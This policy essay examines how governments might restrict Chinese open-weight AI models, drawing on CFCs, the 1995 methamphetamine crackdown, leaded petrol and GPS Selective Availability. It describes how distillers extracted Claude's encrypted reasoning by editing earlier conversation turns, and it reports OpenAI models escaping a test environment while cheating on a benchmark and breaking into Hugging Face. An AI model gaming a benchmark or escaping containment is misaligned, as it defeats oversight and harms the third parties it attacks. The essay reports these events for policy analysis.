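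CFCs did not present this difficulty because their damage to the ozone layer was a side effect. Chemists could remove it without taking away the cold food and working spray cans that customers wanted. Some harms from AI models are also side effects. For example, Bot Mutiny reports that the House committees cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A programmer loses nothing by moving to a model without this fault. But when the harm comes from people deliberately using an ability, a substitute with the same ability is no safer.

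The right substitute depends on the reason for the withdrawal. An equally capable American model solves the problem if the government is worried about dependence on Chinese companies. But if it is worried that anyone can download a strong hacking tool, an American open-weight model with the same ability gives attackers one more option. The committees' report discusses both GLM-5.3's hacking ability and Chinese influence, and building American alternatives addresses only the concern about influence.

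### American open-weight alternatives

The committees' 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative. They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. In a July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen had acknowledged that companies may choose Chinese models for their capability, low cost and flexibility, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). They concluded in November that American developers had not yet matched this combination. Congress is also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports.

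The most prominent new candidate is Beam, from the New York company Reflection AI. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded the company in 2024. It published Beam's weights on 16 October 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets businesses use, alter and redistribute the model freely.

A company that runs GLM-5.3 on its own machines might have to buy or rent more hardware to switch to Beam. At 4 bits per parameter, with a fifth extra for running the model, Beam needs about 300 GB of memory, compared with 192 GB for GLM-5.3. Beam uses only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, which reduces the amount of calculation, but all of them have to be kept in memory.

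Reflection hopes to compensate by making Beam finish tasks in fewer tokens, so it penalised unnecessary token use during reinforcement learning. Antonoglou told Marshall that a careless version of this penalty teaches a model to give up, since doing nothing uses the fewest tokens. To avoid this, Reflection trained Beam for much longer. Over four weeks, Beam made more than 100 million attempts at practice tasks on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Reflection says Beam is three to four times as efficient as other Western open models, but it had not set a price for its own hosted service when it released the weights.

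*Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Beam scored about the same as GLM-5.2 on Reflection's own tests. Z.ai had already replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 in August. A day before Beam's release, Meta released Muse Spark Open, a larger model with 816 billion parameters, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model. By their developers' own figures, neither Beam nor Muse Spark Open matches the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer.

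Independent rankings also show a gap. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that Beam came tenth among open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The House committees cite a ranking in which the best American open-weight model was tenth, behind six Chinese ones. These positions would matter a great deal to someone who needed the strongest available coding agent, but less for customer service, where Beam or Muse Spark Open may well be good enough.

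Businesses already use some American open models heavily. In early October, Nvidia's Nemotron was the sixth most used model on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. The next most used American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was 19th. OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that run models themselves, so they may not reflect the choices of businesses like Airbnb.

A substitute also has to remain available. Reflection has agreements to supply its models to the US Departments of Energy and War, but FutureSearch estimates that Reflection spends roughly $150 million a month on renting computers from SpaceX alone. If Reflection ran out of money, its customers could keep using Beam but would receive no improvements. The House committees say that state investment and subsidised computing help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses and keep prices low. An American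 developer without similar support may struggle to compete for customers who, like the rural carriers, care mainly about price.

Some American models also depend on Chinese ones. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released an open-weight model called Inkling. The last phase of its training used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A ban on every model trained on a Chinese model's outputs could therefore remove one of the substitutes. Before writing such a ban, a government should check whether the models it expects people to switch to would be legal.

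Brookings opposes banning Chinese models and argues that the United States should build better ones. It says bans weaken the incentive to innovate, citing American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices, less choice and less innovation at home. The CFC case suggests a ban can also encourage innovation, since DuPont neglected its substitutes until it expected regulation. But the Montreal Protocol restricted a harmful product regardless of who made it, so DuPont had to invent something better to keep its customers. A ban on Chinese models would protect American developers from their strongest competitors even if their own models didn't improve.

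The committees' narrower proposal, which would bar Chinese models only from federal work and high-risk infrastructure, is easier to defend on this point. American developers would have some guaranteed customers but would still have to compete for everyone else. The government could also phase in the restriction task by task, starting with tasks for which an American model had already passed a test.

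## Finding chokepoints in the supply

A substitute helps only with people willing to switch. Others will keep using a withdrawn model if they can, so a government may also try to cut off their supply. It would look for a chokepoint, a stage of supply controlled by so few parties that acting on them affects most users. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

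A chokepoint works best when a government can name everyone who controls it, users can't quickly get around it, and they need regular new supplies. In 1995 the US government found a supply of drug ingredients that a few companies controlled and that traffickers had to keep replenishing. The traffickers recovered, but only after a severe shortage.

### The 1995 action against methamphetamine suppliers

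A precursor is a chemical that becomes part of a drug. Illegal laboratories made methamphetamine from the precursor ephedrine or its close relative pseudoephedrine, which legitimate companies produced for medicines. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* explains that relying on a manufactured product made methamphetamine traffickers more vulnerable than producers of cocaine or marijuana, who start from plants.

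Earlier controls had already led illegal laboratories to start switching from ephedrine to pseudoephedrine pills. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) made ephedrine manufacturers keep detailed records and report their buyers, but makers of pseudoephedrine pills did not have to record their customers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores*, one family with three shops in southern California sold about 82,000 pounds of pseudoephedrine in less than a year.

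In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that may have provided more than half of the precursors in American methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared records from before and after the shutdown, mostly from California. The records covered the drug's price and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, arrests, and drug use among those arrested.

| Measure | Change after the action | Recovery |
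|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell by 35% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |

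Methamphetamine use among arrestees also fell by 55%. Hospitals, clinics and police forces keep separate records, so a sudden drop in all of them is unlikely to be a coincidence, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule that out. The action therefore probably reduced harm for a time.

Interrupting the supply did not reduce every harm. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. Correctional News repeats a newspaper's claim that crime and addiction fell together when the authorities interrupted the supply in 1995–96 and again in 1998–99, but Dobkin and Nicosia's result deserves more weight because they tested the link statistically.

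Restricting a chokepoint may do little to reduce use if much of the supply doesn't pass through it. American states later began restricting sales of cold medicines at different times, and *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compares states with and without the restrictions. The rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but the study found no evidence that people used less of the drug. This is probably because the rules closed small laboratories that bought pills from pharmacies, while large producers got their ingredients elsewhere. Deleting thousands of little-used AI models from a website could similarly have little effect on how much people use the capability.

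### What a weights file changes

A methamphetamine laboratory needs more precursor for every batch, and a user needs more of the drug for every dose, so blocking the supply soon affected even people who already had some. But someone who has downloaded a model never needs to download it again.

Suppose 10,000 people have a copy of a model and another 1,000 download it each month. If a government blocks 90% of new downloads, 11,200 people will have had a copy after a year, instead of 22,000. The block greatly slows the model's spread, but the original 10,000 still have their copies. A similar block on a drug would leave many existing users without it, because they use up what they have.

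AI users still depend on other people. They may rent computers by the hour, pay for a subscription, need more chips or want a better model next year. A government can expect to achieve more by targeting these continuing needs than by targeting a single download.

| Stage of supply | Who controls it | Whom it reaches | How they can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repositories | Hugging Face and a few others, including Alibaba's ModelScope | People who do not yet have a copy | Mirrors, BitTorrent or a copy from someone else |
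| Cloud hosts | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and smaller companies | People without enough hardware of their own | Buying hardware, moving to a foreign host or concealing what they run |
| App stores | Apple and Google | People who find and use AI on their phones | Using a website, or installing an Android app from elsewhere |
| Payment processors | Visa, Mastercard and the companies that process card payments | Websites and developers that charge money | Cryptocurrency, or giving the model away |
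| Chips | Nvidia and a few other designers, which rely heavily on the manufacturer TSMC | Developers of large models and hosting companies | Smuggling, renting chips abroad or using Chinese ones |
| Developers of the next model | A small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese | People who want something better than they have | Another developer's model |

### Repositories and cloud hosts

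*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. One company can therefore remove a model from where most people would look for it. But people who already have a copy can run it with programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, without contacting Hugging Face again. A government could order internet providers to block foreign repositories, but people can often get round these blocks.

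Cloud hosts have more control over people who use the largest models, such as Kimi K3, because most of these users have to rent the hardware. If a host closes a customer's account, that customer's copy of the model stops running that day.

Few countries have this kind of hardware. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, cited by Gomes, found that only 39 countries had a public cloud region (a cluster of data centres that customers can rent), and only 30 of those had regions with GPUs, the chips that run most large models. The United States and China together had 49 of the 101 GPU regions. Two governments could therefore reach a good part of the market, although the count does not measure how large each region is. If only one of them acted, customers could move to hosts in the other country.

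Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, proposed a version of this approach in June 2026. He argued that the United States could stop companies from hosting or using unapproved models, even though people would continue to download them. Most such companies would probably obey, because hosting companies have to advertise their models to sell them, and companies that use models, such as banks, have auditors. The result would be the kind of rarity MacCarthy expects from a ban.

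This would be a reasonable way to reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese models. It would do less to prevent hacking, because a criminal who rents a server does not have to tell the cloud company which model it runs. The company would need to inspect its customers' machines to find out, and many customers would refuse.

To remove unapproved models, companies such as hospitals would also need to know which models the government had approved. The Trump administration already had what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. As of mid-October, the administration had still not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

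Gomes objects more broadly that restrictions push people towards hidden or foreign services where nobody can check what they do. Some support comes from a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

The survey shows that some employees break workplace bans, but not how many. An organisation counts towards the 69% if it has proof or only a suspicion that the rule is being broken, whether by one employee or half of them. A ban could therefore end most use of a model and still produce this result. Gomes's remedy is sensible however common violations are, because fewer people would have a reason to hide their use if the government offered affordable access through monitored cloud services.

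### App stores and payment companies

Apple and Google control the stores from which most people install phone apps. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns about its handling of personal data. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still open DeepSeek's website. The app returned to the stores in late April.

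The suspension slowed the arrival of new users, but nobody lost access to the model. Removing an app works better against a small product that people would discover only through a store. It can't affect people who run the weights on their own computers, because they don't use the app.

Payment companies can put more pressure on a website because it needs income every month. Visa and Mastercard set rules for the banks and processors that handle card payments, and a processor can drop a website whose content it considers too risky. Few customers will bother with cryptocurrency, so most websites would find it hard to replace card payments, though this pressure doesn't affect people who aren't trying to make money.

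### Models made to imitate real people

Civitai, a website for sharing image generators, shows how far pressure from payment companies can go. Many of its files were small add-ons that each adjusted a general image generator to reproduce a particular person's face and body. People often used these to make sexual images of women without their consent.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of this kind in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of the models. Some models depicted celebrities, but others depicted people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Making a model took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

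In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned all models and images that depicted real people. Its card processor stopped serving it that month anyway because it still allowed other sexual content. Civitai had hosted these models for more than two years despite public criticism, but the threat to its income seems to have led it to ban them quickly.

Users had begun saving the models before the ban. When Civitai first indicated that payment companies were forcing it to change its rules, a group on the chat service Discord began organising an archive. The group worked faster after Civitai announced the ban and gave uploaders little time before removing their models. In July, 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 of the banned models.

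These counts do not show what share of the models survived, because the 35,000 came from an earlier survey with its own definition, and the 5,000 were only the copies people had found on one website.

Even so, the ban made the models harder to use. Civitai had displayed sample images with each model and let visitors generate pictures on its own servers, so they didn't need technical skill or a powerful computer. Someone who found a bare file on Hugging Face had to know what it was and how to run it. The ban probably stopped some casual users, although nobody has published a count.

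The payment companies had little influence over what happened next, because the archivists were volunteers and Hugging Face did not depend on income from their uploads. A website planning a similar removal should give the other large repositories the files' hashes beforehand, so that they can reject exact copies. It should also avoid announcing the deadline in advance. Notice helps legitimate users prepare when a hosted model is retired, but it gives people time to copy harmful files before a website removes them.

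Removal would also have to be ongoing, since anyone with 20 photographs could recreate a deleted model. The general image generators that the add-ons modify were still available.

### Chips and the rule of 16 November

Chips are much easier to count than files, and few companies can make the best chips. Gomes cites estimates by Epoch AI that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large GPU clusters and China has about 15%. Just Security cites similar figures from the Federal Reserve and reports that Chinese models have trailed the leading American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. It attributes part of this gap to America's advantage in computing power.

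Unlike a drug, which is used up, a chip lasts for years. But a developer usually needs more or newer chips to train a better model, and a hosting company needs more as its business grows. Chip controls can therefore slow the arrival of new models.

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could get round the ban by renting the same chips in other countries, because the controls covered shipping the hardware but not using it over the internet. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap on 16 November 2026, effective immediately.

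Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences, because the Commerce Department considers those countries more likely to pass chips on to unauthorised buyers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, adds that companies with sales in progress have 90 days to obtain the licences.

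Suppose a Chinese developer sets up a company in Singapore, which rents several thousand chips from a data centre in Malaysia. The rule is meant to stop companies based in countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips, so it requires the data centre to investigate who owns or controls its customer, directly or indirectly. The investigation is the weak point, because the developer could hide behind several layers of companies and the data centre earns money by accepting the customer.

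The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, shows why officials were worried. It supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and investigators suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Johnson reports it was involved in $12 billion of chip deals with Nvidia.

Smuggling is another way round the controls. By December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months, according to Gomes. At roughly $32,000 each, that would buy about 5,000 chips, enough to run some 400 copies of Kimi K3. Reflection used about twice as many chips, and newer ones, to train Beam. Smugglers can therefore supply people who want to run existing models much more easily than they can supply a leading developer.

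*Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. DeepSeek built its R1 model under American restrictions, which is good evidence for this. Developers without the best chips can also use larger numbers of weaker ones or find more efficient training methods.

But a withdrawal does not require the United States to stay ahead forever. If chip controls delayed the next powerful open-weight model by a few months, defenders would have more time to prepare. The November rule is less than three weeks old, so there is no evidence yet that it has caused any delay.

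### The next model and distillation

People usually move to better models as they appear, so the developers of those models have some control over what becomes widely available. Each can keep its model on its own servers or leave dangerous material out of the training data, but every leading developer has to take one of these precautions. If five companies keep their best models on their own servers and a sixth publishes the weights of a model that is nearly as good, users can download that one.

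Distillation can help the sixth company catch up, but it requires answers from a leading model, and new ones whenever a better model appears. The leading model's provider controls this supply and can refuse customers who misuse it. Distillation is therefore a more promising chokepoint than the distribution of finished weights.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Banning the accounts was not enough, because their operators opened new ones. One network had run more than 20,000 accounts.

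Anthropic therefore tried to make each account less useful to distillers. They mainly want the reasoning Claude writes before it answers, since another model can learn more from this than from the answer alone. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning before sending it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next message so Claude can continue where it left off. Distillers discovered they could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the earlier part of the conversation.

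Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the main countermeasure, in which Anthropic's system now checks that the reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If someone has changed them, the request fails, unless the customer has chosen to let the system discard the reasoning and continue. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several older models it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026. On some models, reasoning also works only for the account that created it or a linked one, so distillers cannot easily move their collection to a new account after a ban.

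*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes two further measures. A filter screens for attempts to extract the reasoning, such as asking Claude to translate it into another language. Anthropic says the filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. Anthropic also places stricter limits on accounts that make repeated attempts, and since 24 September it has charged customers for requests that its most accurate filters block.

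On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the measures had cut the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same reduction, quoting the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of reasoning.

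That is a large effect if the estimate is right, but Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects. If a distiller found a method that Anthropic hasn't noticed, the estimate would overstate the effect.

Restricting an imitator's data also does not reduce its ability proportionally. 许 reports an experiment in which Anthropic trained one model on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and the second scored 71.8%, so an imitator could still learn a good deal from summaries.

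What remains may also be enough for some purposes. If distillers repeated a campaign of 16 million exchanges and the measures stopped 90% to 99% of it, they would still collect 160,000 to 1.6 million exchanges. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to make its small R1 derivatives. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measured the reduction in reasoning, not in whole exchanges, but it shows that the difference between 90% and 99% matters.

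The measures inconvenience honest customers too, some of whom have to rewrite programs that shorten a long conversation or change the available tools partway through it. Anthropic also gave up what it called meaningful revenue by refusing to process trillions of tokens for distillers. A competitor that accepted the distillers would earn that revenue, and its model would become their new source. Anthropic has therefore asked other developers and hosting companies to adopt similar defences.

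The US government may not be able to do much about distillers in China. Lawfare (2026) argues that it lacks the leverage to change the Chinese AI industry, where companies can train on records of people's conversations with American models.

The defences may also help show how much imitators depend on distillation. Anthropic says that Z.ai distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. If Z.ai relied heavily on distillation and the defences hold, its next model should trail those models by more than the four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking. If the defences hold but the gap stays the same, that would support Uren's and Ball's doubts about how much distillation explains.

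## Securing the consent of industry

Companies run most of the chokepoints in the supply of AI, so withdrawing a capability is much easier when they cooperate. A government can compel them, but an unwilling company can dispute the evidence for years and keep selling in countries without a ban.

A company can more easily give up a product that brings in little of its revenue, as CFCs did for DuPont. It is also more willing if it sells the replacement, or if the same rule applies to its rivals, who then can't take its customers. But customers who depend on the product will press the company to keep it, as ChatGPT users did when OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o.

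Leaded petrol is a good test of these factors, because some of the companies involved changed sides.

### How leaded petrol survived the 1920s

An engine "knocks" when its fuel ignites too early, which limits the engine's power. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) discovered that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon of petrol prevented knocking. They knew of other additives, but a penny's worth of lead was enough to treat a gallon. Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, calculated in 1923 that GM could earn about $36 million a year from a fifth of the petrol market (Kovarik, 2005, *ETHYL*).

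Scientists at Harvard, Yale and MIT warned GM privately that the additive was dangerous. When the US Public Health Service asked about the risk, Midgley replied that GM had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. Sales began in February 1923. The following year GM, its part-owner DuPont, and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up a joint company, Ethyl, to sell the fuel.

In October 1924, workers making the lead additive for petrol at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent, and seven of them died. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey then banned leaded petrol.

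The companies blamed the workers for carelessness and said the additive was harmless once diluted. Midgley poured a liquid over his hands to persuade reporters that the additive was safe. The companies could also point to a US Bureau of Mines study that found little danger from exhaust fumes. But GM had a contract that let it control the study's results and when they were released. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial disease, also objected that the bureau had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages where lead dust could not build up.

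The companies' main defence was that nothing else would work. Midgley told the American Chemical Society in April 1925 that science knew of no other suitable material, although the laboratory had found several. A month later, at a federal conference on the fuel, GM's research chief Charles Kettering conceded that alcohols and some other compounds prevented knock, but said they did not solve the problem for most ordinary petrol. Kovarik notes that nobody at the conference asked him to explain why.

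In 1926 the Public Health Service concluded that the diluted additive posed no immediate threat, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, who predicted in April 1925 that the fuel would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens". This is the dilemma that Collingridge described 55 years later.

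### Why carmakers and refiners accepted limits

GM and Standard Oil sold their shares in Ethyl in 1962, so GM no longer had that investment to protect when Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970. Carmakers met the Act's standards for exhaust pollution by fitting catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so GM, which had introduced leaded petrol, now needed unleaded petrol.

*The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) managed the switch to unleaded petrol. From the 1975 model year, cars with catalytic converters had to run on unleaded. The EPA made petrol stations stock it and made carmakers fit fuel inlets that accepted only unleaded nozzles. Drivers of older cars could keep buying leaded petrol until they replaced the car, so few people had to give anything up.

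The EPA also limited lead to protect people's health. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), who worked on drafting the first health-based rule, recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* that the agency issued it in December 1973. Because of delays, refineries did not face binding limits until October 1979. Large refiners then had to average no more than 0.8 grams of lead per gallon across all their petrol, while the smallest could use up to 2.65 grams.

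In August 1981, the Reagan administration announced a review of the limits on lead in petrol. Most people expected it to relax them, and most refiners initially wanted it to. But several large refiners had already paid for equipment that raised petrol's octane rating (its resistance to knock) without lead, and if the limits went, competitors that had not bought such equipment could undercut them. Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, argues that these refiners came to care more about holding their competitors to the limits than about escaping regulation, and that public opinion also pushed the industry towards accepting the limits. New evidence of lead's effects on health made it even harder for the administration to relax them, and in October 1982 the EPA tightened the rules instead. By the mid-1980s, only small refineries and the makers of lead additives still opposed them.

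| Company | What it stood to lose | What it stood to gain | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM in the 1920s | A new and very profitable business | Little | Defended lead |
| GM in the 1970s | Little, after selling Ethyl | Fuel that its new cars could use | Made cars that needed unleaded petrol |
| Large refiners in 1982 | Little, after buying new equipment | Protection from cheaper competitors | Several defended the limits |
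| Small refineries in 1982 | Money for equipment they did not have | Little | Opposed the limits |
| Makers of lead additives | Their market | Nothing | Opposed the limits |

With AI, a government could try to win allies by regulating a related product, as the converter rule did. For example, if hospital regulators accepted only software built on tested models, companies selling to hospitals would press developers for such models. This would not affect a criminal with a saved copy of a model, who doesn't need a regulator's approval.

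### Trading lead allowances

The 1982 rules also made the limits cheaper for small refineries to meet. They set a new limit, an average of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol, and let refiners meet it jointly by trading with each other.

Suppose a large refinery makes 100 million gallons of leaded petrol in three months, with 0.9 grams of lead in each gallon. It uses 90 million grams of lead when the limit allows 110 million, so it can sell the right to use the other 20 million. A small refinery makes 20 million gallons with 2.1 grams in each. It uses 42 million grams but may use only 22 million, so it buys the large refinery's 20 million. Together they average 1.1 grams per gallon, which is the limit. Early allowances usually cost less than a cent per gram, so the small refinery would pay under $200,000 and could put off buying new equipment.

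The EPA lowered the limit to 0.5 grams in 1985 and 0.1 grams in 1986. To ease this last step, it let refiners save unused allowances from 1985 and use them by the end of 1987. They saved allowances for 10.6 billion grams, more than the EPA had expected. Newell and Rogers conclude that trading and saving allowances together cut the industry's costs by hundreds of millions of dollars.

The scheme was harder to police than a fixed limit. Some service stations discovered that mixing alcohol into leaded petrol lowered its average lead content and gave them allowances to sell. About 600 of these blenders eventually reported to the EPA, compared with roughly 250 ordinary refineries, and their reports were full of errors. While EPA staff sorted through the reports by hand, companies could sell invalid allowances or disappear.

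Trading allowances worked for lead because the harm depended on the total amount cars emitted, wherever the petrol came from. It would not work for publishing dangerous model weights, because a single developer that bought an allowance could supply everyone.

### Falling blood lead and the last markets

Between 1978 and 1991, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78%, to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre, according to a US government announcement that the CDC released. Children's levels kept falling after 1991. Quest Diagnostics' *Childhood blood lead levels have declined by 95%* summarises national surveys in which the average for children aged one to five fell from 15.2 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–80 to 0.83 in 2011–16.

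The government attributed most of the earlier fall to the removal of lead from petrol and other sources. Newell and Rogers cite an estimate that the limits on refineries account for about 36% of the fall in petrol lead between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. Much of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with ones that needed unleaded petrol. The United States banned lead in road fuel in 1996, when hardly any remained.

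Companies that still depended on lead additives looked for customers abroad. One was Octel, later renamed Innospec, which had long made most of its money from the lead additive tetraethyl lead. In March 2010 it pleaded guilty in American and British courts and agreed to pay about $40 million. It had bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying the additive. According to the American authorities, it also paid to make a competitor's additive fail a field test in Iraq. A company that depends heavily on a product may therefore try to block substitutes as well as bans.

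Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for road vehicles, stopped in July 2021, 25 years after the American ban and 96 years after the conference at which Kettering defended the fuel. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* credits a partnership led by the United Nations Environment Programme and the World Health Organization with completing the phase-out. It also warns against replacing lead with manganese or benzene, which are also harmful.

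Georgia Tech notes that small aeroplanes still burn leaded fuel. Many of their engines need its high octane rating, and a replacement has to be reliable in all of them because an engine failure in the air can kill. Aircraft owners still depend on leaded fuel, as drivers once did.

### GPS Selective Availability

A restriction can also fail because companies make it pointless. The US military developed the satellite navigation system GPS and worried that enemies would use it to guide weapons, so it added errors to the civilian signal under a policy called Selective Availability. The errors affected the satellites' clocks and the positions they reported. *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026) gives the civilian signal's accuracy as about 101 metres, compared with 16 metres for approved military users.

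Engineers soon found a way to remove most of the error. Two receivers near each other are wrong by almost the same amount, so one placed at a precisely known position can measure the error for both. If it shows a position 80 metres too far north, it can broadcast a correction, and nearby receivers shift their own readings 80 metres south. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration awarded a $475 million contract for a national network that would do this for aircraft, while another part of the government was still adding the error.

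A market had also grown up around the degraded signal, and every new customer added to the pressure to stop degrading it. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US military had so few receivers that soldiers used civilian ones, which their own government was making less accurate. A 1994 forecast put sales of GPS equipment over the following decade at $42 billion if the signal stayed degraded and $64 billion if it did not.

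President Clinton promised in 1996 to end Selective Availability within a decade and did so at the start of May 2000. By then, the military could jam GPS in a war zone without degrading it for the rest of the world. Porteous and Kaplan attribute the outcome mainly to the speed of American innovation, but the ability to jam was probably just as important, because it let officials end the policy without giving up their aim.

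Lead limits became easier to defend as refiners invested in meeting them, but companies' investment in getting around Selective Availability made that policy harder to defend. Before proposing a restriction on AI, a government should therefore ask whether the restriction will encourage companies to invest in complying or in finding workarounds.

Porteous and Kaplan compare Selective Availability with the filters on Fable 5, which send some questions to a weaker model but leave the ability in place. The military also had an encrypted signal, which was much harder for outsiders to use because they lacked the key. If the comparison holds, withholding a model is likely to be a more lasting restriction than releasing it with a fault that users can correct. But the government owned every GPS satellite, and nobody has similar control over AI. Civilians had also never had the full military signal,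 so the case is better evidence about keeping a restriction than about withdrawing a capability.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within days reports emerged that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese models. On 24 July, American technology companies responded with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a public letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. In *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, Shepard (2026) describes the two companies as joint leaders of the effort.

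The first 25 signatories of the open-weights letter included Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of them sold access to a leading closed model. Google and OpenAI, which do, signed over the following weekend. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon and DoorDash.

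OpenAI's signature was a surprise because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published two days before the letter, reported that both companies were warning officials about powerful open-weight models. The two positions are compatible, since OpenAI had told Axios that it wanted a national system for testing models, and signing the letter did not commit it to publishing any weights.

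One of the signatories' three main arguments is that open weights increase competition by letting many companies build on advanced models, which lowers the prices of AI, chips and cloud services. This is convincing. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, use Chinese models.

The signatories also argue that open weights give customers control, because a business can keep its data on its own machines and no provider can take the model away. The Fable 5 suspension supports this argument. The signatories accept that the developer loses control of the weights in return.

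Their argument about security is more open to dispute. They say defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outsiders can find and fix faults in an open model. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which an open model helped to investigate, supports the first claim. The attackers were OpenAI's closed models, which had escaped from a test environment while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

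The second part relies on an imperfect comparison with open-source software. Programmers can read source code and correct a faulty line, but nobody can read a model's weights this way. Also, users of open-source software want its security fixes, whereas someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to install a safer version.

### Anthropic's position and its critics

Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous abilities "a public good" and argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to launch attacks. His argument is closer to Peng's view of a ban than to MacCarthy's.

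Amodei also wants stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to agree to them. Amodei thinks it might, at least to tests for biological weapons risks, because those weapons threaten China too.

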